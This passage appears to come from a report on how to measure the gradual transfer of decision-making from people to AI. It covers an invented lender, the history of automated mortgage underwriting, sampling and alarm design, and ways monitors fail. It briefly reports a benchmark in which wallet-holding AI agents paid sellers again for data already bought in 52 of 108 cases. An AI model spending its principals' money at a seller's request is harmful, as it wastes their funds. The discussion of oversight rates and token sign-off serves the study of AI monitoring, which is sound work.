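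A monitor should record who sets each agent's rules and who can switch it off, and report spending power by company as well as in total. To test whether it can steer spending, the company behind a shopping agent could change how the agent ranks supermarkets for a random sample of households. If the money moves as the company intended, the company can steer it. If neither the households nor the company can redirect the spending, that is better evidence that the AI has control.

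Sellers may gain control as well. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that had a wallet and could buy data for financial research. When a seller asked the agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases. Counting those payments as a gain in power for AI would be misleading, since the sellers got the agents to spend money for nothing.

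## Which unit gives the earliest reliable warning

An invented lender makes it possible to compare all the units on the same events. Each month it decides 10,000 small loans of $10,000 and 100 large loans of $2 million, and its board sets one credit policy. Before AI arrives, its staff work 16,000 hours a month, about 100 full-time jobs, for $707,000 in pay. AI then takes on more of the work in four stages:

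1. AI drafts documents.
2. AI also decides the small loans, and nobody signs them off.
3. AI recommends a decision on every large loan, and the officers approve whatever it recommends.
4. AI writes the policy options from which the board chooses.

### The lender in six units

The lender's work has 20 types of task. AI does eight of them at stage 1 and one more at each later stage, so its share of tasks rises from 40% (8 of 20) to 55% (11 of 20).

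For hours and wages, the baseline is the work that staff did before AI, at what the lender paid for it then:

| Stage | Hours saved | Pay per hour | Pay saved | Total hours saved | Total pay saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | $50 | $80,000 | 1,600 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | $30 | $150,000 | 6,600 | $230,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | 6,700 | $240,000 |
| 4 | 40 | $100 | $4,000 | 6,740 | $244,000 |

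Dividing the last two columns by 16,000 hours and $707,000 gives the AI shares.

The lender makes 10,101 decisions a month, counting the policy as one. From stage 2 onwards, AI formally makes 10,000 of them, or 99%. The small loans are worth $100 million and the large ones $200 million, so AI commits $100 million out of $300 million, or 33%, without a human sign-off. The last unit also weights loans by value, but counts each one under whoever has effective authority over it. It reaches 100% at stage 3, when the officers no longer decide anything.

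| AI share of | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Hours | 10% | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| Wages | 11% | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Decisions, by count and formal authority | 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Money committed without sign-off | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Decisions, by money and effective authority | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

At stage 3, people lose control of two thirds of the money, and only the last unit shows it. The measure based on hours rises by 0.6 percentage points and the one based on wages by 1.4, changes that a survey would probably miss. The two measures based on formal authority don't change, because the officers still sign.

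#### Why stage 4 leaves no trace

Stage 4 doesn't stand out in any of the units. The task share rises by 5 percentage points, but it would rise just as much if AI took over booking meeting rooms. The policy is one decision in 10,101, so crediting AI with all of it would add only 0.01 points to the share by count. Setting a policy doesn't commit any money by itself, so a share weighted by money wouldn't rise. The effective-authority measure can't rise because it is already at 100%.

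That 100% figure also doesn't distinguish stage 3, where AI decides every loan under a policy that people wrote, from stage 4, where AI has shaped the policy too.

A separate series for rules would record the new policy if the policy changed the outcome of, say, 5% of small loans, or $5 million a month. But the monitor would still attribute the decision to the board unless it also tested for agenda control.

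### Early warnings and false alarms

Suppose the four stages come a year apart, and two years after stage 3 the officers can no longer judge a large loan by themselves. Suppose also that 100 lenders reach stage 1, 50 of them go on to stage 2, and 30 go on to stage 3. We can then compare three alarms for the loss of the officers' judgement:

| What sets off the alarm | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
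| The task share jumps at stage 1 | 4 years | 70 out of 100 |
| Unsupervised money jumps at stage 2 | 3 years | 20 out of 50 |
| Effective authority jumps at stage 3 | 2 years | 0 out of 30 |

The earliest alarm is usually false, and the last one is always correct in this example only on the assumption that a monitor detects stage 3 immediately. An organisation that tests its reviewers once a year could lose half of the two-year lead.

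The next table rates each unit on the five tests for a good warning sign. The ratings are judgements based on the lender and the evidence for each unit.

| Unit | Tracks influence | Moves early | Avoids false alarms | Data exist | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Hours | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Wages | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
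| Decisions, by count and formal authority | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Money committed without sign-off | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Decisions, by money and effective authority | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |

The ratings for wages also reflect actual pay, which is related to how much institutions need people but tends to change late. The lender's wage share avoids this delay only because it values the work at the old pay rates.

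### A test on US mortgages

US mortgage lending is a real case similar to the invented lender, with more than thirty years of data. In the early 1990s, underwriters, the staff who assess a loan's risk, still judged most applications by hand. In 1995, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released software to do this, called Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter respectively. Both programs were much simpler than today's AI, but they raised the same question of who decides.

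*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997. Lenders complained about the cost, which was about $400 per Loan Prospector approval in late 1995. Use then rose sharply in 1998 during a refinancing boom, when lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters. By 2001, the systems handled about 60% of the loans that the two companies bought. A study published by the housing regulator FHFA estimates that three quarters of all new mortgages in 2002 went through some automated system.

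#### Which series moved first

| Series | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Lenders began to automate their operations | 1980s |
| Loan size relative to income | Rose among the first users of Loan Prospector | 1994–1996 |
| Time to process a refinancing | Fell sharply | 1995–1998 |
| Share of loans going through the two systems | Rose from under a quarter to about 60% | 1997–2001 |
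| Jobs in mortgage lending | Rose, then fell | Rose until 2005, fell by late 2007 |

A task count would probably have moved first, about ten years before underwriting changed, though nobody seems to have published one. But the warning would have been vague, because the FHFA study found that automation brought the largest efficiency gains in servicing, which includes answering customers and tracking payments. Much of that work involves no decision about who gets a loan.

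In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found a dramatic fall in processing times for refinancing but none for loans to buy a home, where the closing date often depends on when people can move. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that the software itself saved only about four days per loan.

Mortgage employment would have been a misleading unit. MortgageDaily.com's *Mortgage Employment Edges Up* (2003) reports that the industry added 123,000 jobs between January 2001 and February 2003, when automated underwriting was already common. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Layoffs Continued in December* reports that average employment rose from 467,700 in 2004 to 489,900 in 2005. Employment did not fall below 400,000 until November 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Mortgage Industry Continues to Shrink as Lenders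 Scale Back Employment Rolls* (2008). By then the housing market was in trouble, which is a more likely cause of the decline than software that lenders had used for a decade.

The figures for a single occupation are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) shows 120,000 full-time loan interviewers and clerks in 2000 and 184,000 in 2006. Nearly all of the increase came in a single jump in 2003, so it may partly reflect a change in how the Bureau classified jobs, but the figures show no sign of a fall while the software was spreading.

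#### Two systems with different rules

The first lenders to use the two systems provide the most useful evidence. Both groups automated the same kind of decision at about the same time, but only Loan Prospector's users also got new rules. Loan Prospector applied a statistical model that lenders couldn't inspect, whereas early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Lenders tended to choose the system of the company that already bought most of their loans, so the groups probably didn't differ much in how much they wanted new rules.

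Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the time from application to closing fell by similar amounts, 3.6 days for Loan Prospector and 3.0 days for Desktop Underwriter. But lending changed more at the lenders that used Loan Prospector. The share of their loans that exceeded 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points relative to lenders that used Desktop Underwriter, from an average of 22%. House prices also rose faster in areas where the Loan Prospector lenders had a large share of the market.

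A monitor that counted tasks, hours or automated decisions would have found little difference between the two groups. It would also have missed the change around 1997, when Desktop Underwriter began to apply rules much like Loan Prospector's, because the system still handled the same share of loans.

The rules within a single system could also change a lot. Foote and colleagues describe a sample of about 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac used to test its software. The 1995 version of Loan Prospector accepted 44.8% of them, and the 2000 version accepted more than 87%, so the update changed the result for at least 42% of the same loans. At the invented lender, a change of that size would affect at least 4,200 small loans a month, but none of the six AI shares would change.

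The first warning about the new rules came from lenders in the 1994 pilot of Loan Prospector, who reported that it allowed larger debt payments relative to income. By 1996, a journalist had described approvals for borrowers whose debt payments were as high as 72% of their income, when manual guidelines typically set the limit at 36%. Interviews with the pilot lenders could have revealed the change about four years before use of the systems began to grow rapidly.

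That gap also matters when measuring effects. Foote and colleagues attribute the 2000s housing boom to optimism about future prices, not to looser lending rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think the software may have contributed to the boom's early stages, and criticise the earlier work for assuming that lenders adopted the systems as soon as they were released. They make a good case on timing, but their estimates of the national effect are more speculative than their comparison of the two groups. Anyone who dates a handover from a product's release could easily make the same mistake.

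#### Did human influence fall?

Individual underwriters clearly lost influence, and lenders had good reason to rely on them less. In Freddie Mac's test, human reviewers spent six months on the loans and accepted 51.6%. According to Foote and colleagues, the loans the reviewers accepted were slightly more likely than the average loan in the sample to fall 90 days behind on payments. The loans that the 1995 software accepted fell behind at about a fifth of the average rate.

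The underwriters kept some influence. Loan Prospector marked most applications "accept" or "caution", but a lender could still approve a "caution" after a manual review or refuse an "accept". The share of loans that went through the software therefore overstates the share that it decided. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, note that lenders often set tougher standards than the automated systems, and a history of underwriting from Duke University also describes lenders' discretion as significant.

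In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang studied a policy that increased reliance on algorithms for people with low credit scores and large loans relative to their means. Lending to these borrowers grew a lot, but their risk of default changed little. This suggests that human reviewers had been holding back many loans and that their caution did little to prevent defaults.

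Much of the influence that underwriters lost went to other people. Staff at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac built the models and chose how much risk to accept. According to the FHFA study, the two companies already set the terms of most ordinary fixed-rate mortgages before the software arrived, because lenders wanted loans they could sell. The software made those terms easier to enforce and harder for outsiders to read. Automation was also one of several reasons lending became more concentrated, with the ten largest lenders' share of new mortgages rising from 17% in 1990 to 61% in 2002.

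Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in counties whose lenders relied on the same system. We would expect this when a few people can change the rules for many lenders at once.

Measuring effective authority in 2001 would probably have shown software with a high and rising share. This would have been a correct warning that underwriters were losing control, but a largely false one about people in general. This is only one case, and the software of the 1990s could not propose a new credit policy, which AI does at stage 4. Still, it shows that even the best of the six units can give a false alarm unless the monitor also records who sets the rules.

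### The best case for each unit

The case for tracking tasks is that work usually changes before authority does. An organisation that lets AI prepare its loan files has already connected the AI to its data and got its staff used to the output, so letting it recommend a decision is a small further step. Workers also seem to carry AI use over from one task to another. Task data cover the whole economy and cost little to collect, so even a noisy signal can be useful if acting on it takes little effort. Having 70 false alarms out of 100 may be acceptable if each leads only to a few interviews, but not if each halts a project.

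**Hours.** Total hours barely change at stage 3, but the time per large loan may change a lot. The 100 hours saved come to one hour for each of the 100 large loans. If an officer used to spend 75 minutes on a large loan, the review now takes 15 minutes, a fall of 80%. That would be a strong reason to test whether the officers still judge the loans. Countrywide, a large mortgage company, built an early underwriting system mainly to increase a similar ratio, the number of loans per employee.

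Wages can be tracked through payroll records, which are audited and go back decades, and few managers would change pay just to improve an AI statistic. Wages also give more weight than hours to senior staff. The 140 hours saved at stages 3 and 4 are 2.1% of all hours saved, but 5.7% of the pay. That is still far too little for an alarm, so the better reason to use wages is that they show whether people are losing the bargaining power and tax base that institutions depend on.

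**Decisions by count.** A count of fully automated decisions is easy to define and check, because software can log every case that nobody reviewed. It gives the invented lender an unmistakable signal at stage 2. The 99% figure overstates how much money is involved, but it does describe the applicants' experience, because the system alone now decides nearly all their cases.

**Unsupervised money** gives a more proportionate reading of 33% at stage 2. Payment systems can update it daily, without surveys or judgements about anyone's state of mind. Spending limits can give an even earlier signal. This unit is probably the best choice for someone who has time to track only one formal measure.

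**Effective authority** is the only unit that detects stage 3, where the largest transfer occurs. Data on it are scarce because an organisation has to test its own reviewers, but the lender wouldn't need to test many because it has only 100 large loans a month, which account for two thirds of the money. Planting errors in a few recommendations each month would gradually show whether the officers catch them.

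### Verdict

Weighting decisions by money and effective authority gives the earliest reliable warning. This measure misses stage 1, but nobody has lost influence over a loan by then. It detects the handover of small loans at the same time as the formal measures do. It is also the only measure that detects the handover of large loans, probably while the officers still have the skills to take the work back.

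Unsupervised money is the best substitute where nobody has tested the reviewers. But a low reading isn't reassuring, because the figure stays at 33% even when the officers approve everything. Tracking tasks helps decide which departments to test first.

Reviewers at the first Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter lenders may have deferred to the software equally often, but the consequences differed because the two systems applied different rules. A monitor therefore also needs a separate record of rule changes, including who proposed them and how many decisions they alter. Without it, the monitor would miss stage 4 at the invented lender, as well as an update like the one that nearly doubled Loan Prospector's acceptance rate.

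### How the verdict changes with the fear

#### Job loss

For someone worried mainly about jobs, hours and wages are the right units and effective authority is nearly irrelevant. By stage 4, AI has replaced 6,740 hours a month, or about 42 full-time jobs. Stage 2 accounts for 74% of those hours, and stages 3 and 4 together for 2%.

The history of mortgages shows why a monitor shouldn't rely on total employment. After stage 4, the invented lender needs 9,260 hours of human work a month. If its lending grew by 73% and the work grew in proportion, it would need 16,000 hours again, and employment would be back to its earlier level. When lending fell back, the jobs would disappear all at once. Hours per loan would show the change much sooner, and so might a fall in hiring.

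#### Loss of democratic control

Money is a poor weight for public decisions, because people's rights don't depend on the size of their loan. If every borrower counts equally, the AI share by effective authority at stage 2 is 99% instead of 33%. For an office that awards benefits or permits, the higher figure is probably closer to what citizens care about.

Stage 4 also becomes the main concern. A parliament that votes on options written by AI is in the same position as the lender's board, but its decisions affect far more people. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in groups that make high-stakes decisions, including in democratic government. Such a minimum would limit AI votes, but a fully human parliament could meet it and still depend on AI for its options.

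Kulveit and colleagues propose political measures other than voting, including the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. The second measure tracks the feared loss of human influence more directly but is harder to apply, and laws can become complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Mortgage lending suggests a simpler check: whether outsiders can read the rules. Freddie Mac published its manual guidelines but kept Loan Prospector's algorithm secret. In 2000, after borrowers and lenders had grown frustrated, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae released limited information about the factors their systems used.

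#### Irreversibility

Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring their influence. None of the six units measures whether people have such means, so two organisations could both have an AI share of 100% even if people could realistically regain influence in only one of them.

For the invented lender, taking back decisions on small loans would require 5,000 hours of work a month, or about 31 full-time staff, which is expensive but possible if the lender can hire and train people. Taking back decisions on large loans would require only 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job, and would cost little as long as somebody can still judge a $2 million loan. The AI share therefore doesn't show how hard each handover would be to reverse.

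Whether an organisation can manage without its AI system can also depend on how busy it is. In the refinancing boom of 1998, for example, a lender that wanted to return to manual underwriting would have needed extra underwriters just when its workload was highest.

There are practical reasons to keep the capacity to do the work without AI. Khoei (2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans got much worse relative to human underwriters during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the data had become less reliable. Lenders that still had experienced underwriters could fall back on them. The best early indicator of losing this capacity is how many people can still do the work well without AI. The lender could measure it by having officers decide a few large loans each month before they see any recommendation, and then comparing how those loans perform.

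## Building and running a monitor

A small team could monitor a city government with this procedure:

1. Choose a few domains where bad decisions do serious harm, such as benefits and purchasing.
2. List the most consequential decisions in each domain.
3. Draw a random sample of the routine cases, and take every one of the rare, large ones.
4. For each case, record who proposed the outcome, who chose it and who could still reverse it.
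5. Weight the cases by what is at stake.
6. Repeat on a fixed schedule with the same rules.
7. Publish the results with their uncertainty.

For the second step, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test, which is whether a decision to go ahead could do serious or lasting harm if it were mistaken. At an AI company, decisions that meet this test include approving a costly training run, releasing a model and weakening the oversight of AI agents. A city's list might include ending a family's benefits and signing any contract above $5 million.

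The three entries in the fourth step can differ widely. AI might propose the outcome in 80% of benefit cases and effectively choose it in 30%, while in 10% nobody could reverse it before the family lost its home. Each figure would require a different response, so the monitor should publish all three. The second figure is the hardest to establish and depends on evidence such as planted errors.

### How many cases to sample

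Suppose the city decides 20,000 benefit claims a year. The monitor draws 400 at random and finds that AI effectively decided 120 of them, or 30%. The margin of error is:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share in the sample and n is the number of cases. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. A sample of 400 would be almost as precise for a country with 2 million claims. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

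The formula accounts only for sampling error. Suppose the monitor's staff can't agree who decided 40 of the 400 cases, and the count of 120 includes 20 of them. The share in the sample could be anywhere from 25% to 35%, and sampling error widens the range to about 21% to 40%. The monitor should publish the wider range. Better evidence on the disputed cases would narrow it more than a larger sample would.

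### Why large decisions need a full count

The city also awards 20 contracts a year, worth $10 million each. If the average claim is worth $5,000, the claims add up to $100 million and the contracts to $200 million. Suppose AI effectively decides 30% of the claims and five of the contracts. AI's true share by money is then $80 million out of $300 million, or 27%.

A random sample of 400 from all 20,020 decisions would miss every contract about two times in three. If it caught one, that contract would make up 83% of the sample's value and swamp everything else:

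| What the sample contains | AI share by money |
|---|---|
| No contracts | 30% |
| One contract that people decided | 5% |
| One contract that AI decided | 88% |

Examining all 20 contracts and sampling only the claims solves this problem. The contracts then add no sampling error, and the margin of error for the combined share is only 1.5 points. Examining every contract takes little extra work because there are few large decisions.

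### Setting an alarm

A monitor's builders should decide in advance how large a change would call for action. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* sets out detailed rules for doing this. The Lab launched its Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 to look for signs of explosive, AI-driven economic growth in 12 US data series. It rates each series in three steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how the series typically swings around it.
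2. Simulate many possible histories with similar swings, but hold the trend flat at its 2010 level.
3. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated values. A reading from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is "mild" evidence, and one at the 95th or above is "strong". A reading at or below the 20th percentile is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral".

These were the ratings in the update of 1 July 2026:

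| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and other information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

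The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported seven neutral, three mild and two strong ratings for May. Only the rating for real interest rates has changed since then, from neutral to mild. Overall, the Lab saw "no decisive evidence".

#### What the capital share teaches

Capital's share of income is what remains after labour's share, so this strong signal reflects the same long decline in labour's share. Anyone who followed only this series would conclude that an AI takeoff had begun, although the productivity series shows no sign of one.

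The rating is strong partly because the trend is flat. Suppose a share stood at 40% in 2010 and kept rising at its earlier rate of 0.3 points a year, reaching 44.8% by 2026. If 95% of the simulated values were below 43%, the tracker would rate this as strong evidence, even though the trend had not changed. The Lab chose this rule deliberately, because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence.

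Other evidence suggests that AI is not the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity growth appeared small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports a similar view from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon.

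Following 12 series helps, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the series moved independently and nothing had changed since 2010, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one strong rating (1 − 0.95^12) and a 12% chance of at least two. But some of the series are closely related, so two alarms may be little more evidence of change than one.

#### An alarm for the city

Despite its drawbacks, a flat baseline suits detecting gradual disempowerment. If the AI share rose by three points every year, an alarm triggered by a break in the trend would never go off.

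The city could therefore compare every annual sample with the first one. With 400 cases in each sample and a share of about 30%, chance alone would produce a rise of 2.7 points or more one time in five, and a rise of 5.3 points or more one time in twenty. Those rises could serve as the thresholds for a mild and a strong alarm. A steady rise of three points a year would typically set off the mild alarm after one year and the strong one after two. The city might respond to a mild alarm with a few interviews, and to a strong one by planting errors in the department concerned.

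These alarms detect a change, but they don't show what level of AI decision-making is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as a research priority. For now, any fixed ceiling on the AI share is a matter of judgement.

### One index or several indicators

A single number is easier to publicise than a dozen. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators into one index. Supporters think an index can capture something real and will attract the attention of the media and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights in any index arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute, but warns that an index may hide serious failings in one area.

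Suppose people in one city write 90% of its contracts and decide 90% of its benefit claims, but write only 10% of the policy options that reach its council. In a second city, all three figures are 60%. We can combine the figures by adding them and dividing by three (the arithmetic mean), or by multiplying them and taking the cube root (the geometric mean):

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
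| First city | 63% | 43% |
| Second city | 60% | 60% |

The first city has more human influence by one method and much less by the other. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* calls this compensability and advises builders to consider whether to allow it.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean has a large effect in a real index too. In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues used 117 indicators to score 27 countries on their vulnerability to AI-related threats to democracy. New Zealand ranked 10th with the arithmetic mean and 19th with the geometric mean because it scored relatively weakly on polarisation. Other choices of method rarely changed the ranking much.

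*The AI Power Disparity Index* goes further in keeping the figures separate. It would describe one group's power over another in six dimensions, including the resources the group has, the means by which it uses them and what the other group gives up by complying. It proposes starting with four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government), which gives 12 one-way relationships and 72 entries. Experts would choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which they answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's views and answer again until the responses settle.

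This index, which nobody has built yet, defines power as a relation among human actors, so it would not measure how much power has passed to AI systems. It could complement a monitor of AI decisions by showing whether the technology companies are gaining the control that other people lose.

Separate figures are better for tracking gradual disempowerment. Keeping control over benefit claims can't make up for losing control over the policy options, since those options may change how the city decides every later claim. If a headline figure is needed, it could be the indicator that has deteriorated most.

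### The existing dashboard

*Tracking AI Influence* is already a public dashboard for gradual disempowerment, with space for three key indicators and a feed of news about AI in government, business and society. A copy of the page saved in May 2026 shows only "Loading..." in place of the three values. The live site may have worked normally that day, but the copy has no readings to compare with later ones. A monitor should therefore also publish its figures in a plain, dated file.

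A second project is at an earlier stage. AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* proposes grouping decisions by type, such as filtering or ranking, instead of by industry. For each type, researchers would test how AI models perform under conditions that impair human judgement, such as time pressure. They would then study how often people give up their influence in everyday work and combine the results into a measure of risk. If similar decisions fail in similar ways, findings from hiring could also apply to medicine, but the project has not yet tested that assumption. It plans to have prototype monitoring tools in the second half of 2026.

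### How a monitor fails, and how it shows

| Failure | Effect on the figures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Managers relabel AI decisions as advice | The AI share drops suddenly | Outcomes stay the same and staff override almost nothing |
| Staff sign without checking | The formal AI share looks low | Reviews are very short and planted errors get through |
| Somebody changes a definition | The series jumps | Old cases also jump when staff score them by the new rule |
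| Firms are missing | The share can drift away from the truth | The sample doesn't match official business registers |
| AI companies supply the data | The companies decide what outsiders see | Nobody else can repeat the count |

**Relabelling and token sign-off.** Unless the attribution rule depends on effective authority, the city could cut its recorded AI share to zero by having its software "recommend" refusals that staff always accept. Token sign-off can also happen in good faith. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can shape people's judgement by shifting their attention and confidence, while they remain responsible for the final decision. Asking reviewers whether they really decided is therefore a weak check.

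**Changed definitions.** By August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had renamed its Takeoff Tracker the Transformation Tracker. Its ratings had covered evidence of explosive growth driven by AI, but now covered evidence of an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The 12 series and the rating rules stayed the same, so the ratings are still comparable. But a reader who saw "mild evidence" under both names might not realise that it now referred to a different outcome. When a monitor changes a rule that affects its figures, it should publish at least one round of results under both the old and new rules.

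A monitor that follows a fixed sample of firms misses new ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's companion dashboard on employment uses payroll data from 25,000 firms that were in the sample for all of the past five years. This limits distortions from firms changing payroll provider, and the Lab acknowledges that the sample doesn't represent the whole US labour market. But the sample would exclude a company founded last year to run mainly on AI agents. Suppose AI makes 20% of decisions at 100 established firms and 90% at 20 new ones of the same size. A fixed sample would show 20%, but the true share is 32%.

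A monitor can also reward secrecy if it ignores missing data. Snell and colleagues leave out any indicator that a country lacks, without lowering its score. If a monitor did the same, the first city could raise its average from 63% to 90% by withholding its figure for policy options. It is safer to publish the range of averages possible without the missing figure, in this case 60% to 93%.

**AI companies' own data.** Pistillo and colleagues found that AI companies' disclosures of how much they delegate to AI are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own metrics. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most about 0.0001% of all the activity. For OpenAI, they estimate that 0.001% to 0.01% of its coding agents' records were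 escalated for review. These percentages don't show which company supervises its agents more closely, because escalating a record is different from having a person read it.

Research on users also depends on AI companies for data. *Who's in Charge?* rated conversations from Claude.ai for signs of disempowerment, so outsiders could repeat the work only if Anthropic shared the data. A legal duty to report isn't enough without common definitions, as Europe's platforms showed when they published conflicting counts of the same moderation decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to set common definitions for AI companies, focusing first on who reviews AI's work and who makes the decisions.

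### Audits, minimum participation and reversal tests

#### Agency audits

Developers already test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Boudreaux told RAND in June 2026 that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux want such tests to measure when AI reduces the number of people in the groups that can settle a matter, influences outcomes or shapes the options.

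The effect depends on how an organisation uses the model. The same model might draft letters in one office and decide claims in another. AHA Labs makes a similar point, arguing that testing the model or the person alone is incomplete. An audit would therefore have to cover several realistic settings with people in them, which is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. The audit would probably be most useful for deciding where the monitor should sample first.

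#### Human participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimums for human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Each field would have its own minimum, depending on what makes its decisions legitimate and how easily people could reverse them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests varying human involvement by risk. AI could act alone on low-risk work such as data entry, would need human supervision for moderate-risk work and could only support a human decision in high-risk cases such as the use of autonomous weapons.

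The main drawback of requiring human involvement is delay, which takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose a process has ten one-day steps, and the law reserves one for a person. Removing that person would save 10% of the time. If AI cut the other nine steps to one day in total, removing the person would save half. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that keeps people involved could fall behind rivals that don't, so a minimum level of human involvement would be much easier to sustain if it applied to all of them.

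Requiring a minimum level of human supervision can also produce the token sign-off it is supposed to prevent. *Human-controllable AI* puts content moderation in the group that needs supervision. Platforms in the EU labelled about 1.6 billion moderation decisions as fully automated in six months. Having a person approve each one would take about 4,300 full-time staff at ten seconds per decision, or more than 50,000 at two minutes. Platforms would have a strong incentive to choose ten seconds. Careful review of a random sample would give people more real control for less money.

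#### Reversal tests

According to Moon and Boudreaux, restoring human decision-making takes people with the necessary expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and working arrangements for deciding things together.

The city could test whether it can still take the work back by switching off the AI in its benefits office for a week. Suppose the office normally decides 400 claims a week, and its staff manage 100 without AI, at the usual standard. Going back to human decisions would take about four times as many staff. If staff managed only 60 claims in the same test a year later, the city would be losing its ability to take the work back, even if the AI share had stayed at 30%.

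The drill would leave 300 families waiting longer for a decision, which is a serious objection. The city could reduce the harm by having a tenth of the staff handle a random tenth of the claims without AI, so that only about 30 families would wait longer. Or staff could decide a sample by themselves while the AI continued to handle every claim. That would delay nobody and would show whether staff still have the skills to decide claims, but not whether the office could find the files, calculate the payments and send the letters without the system.

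Unannounced drills are more informative because staff who know the date can prepare. Keeping people in practice costs money every year, for a benefit that may never come. That cost is easier to justify for the short list of consequential decisions the monitor already tracks than for a task like sorting the post, where it would be wasteful.
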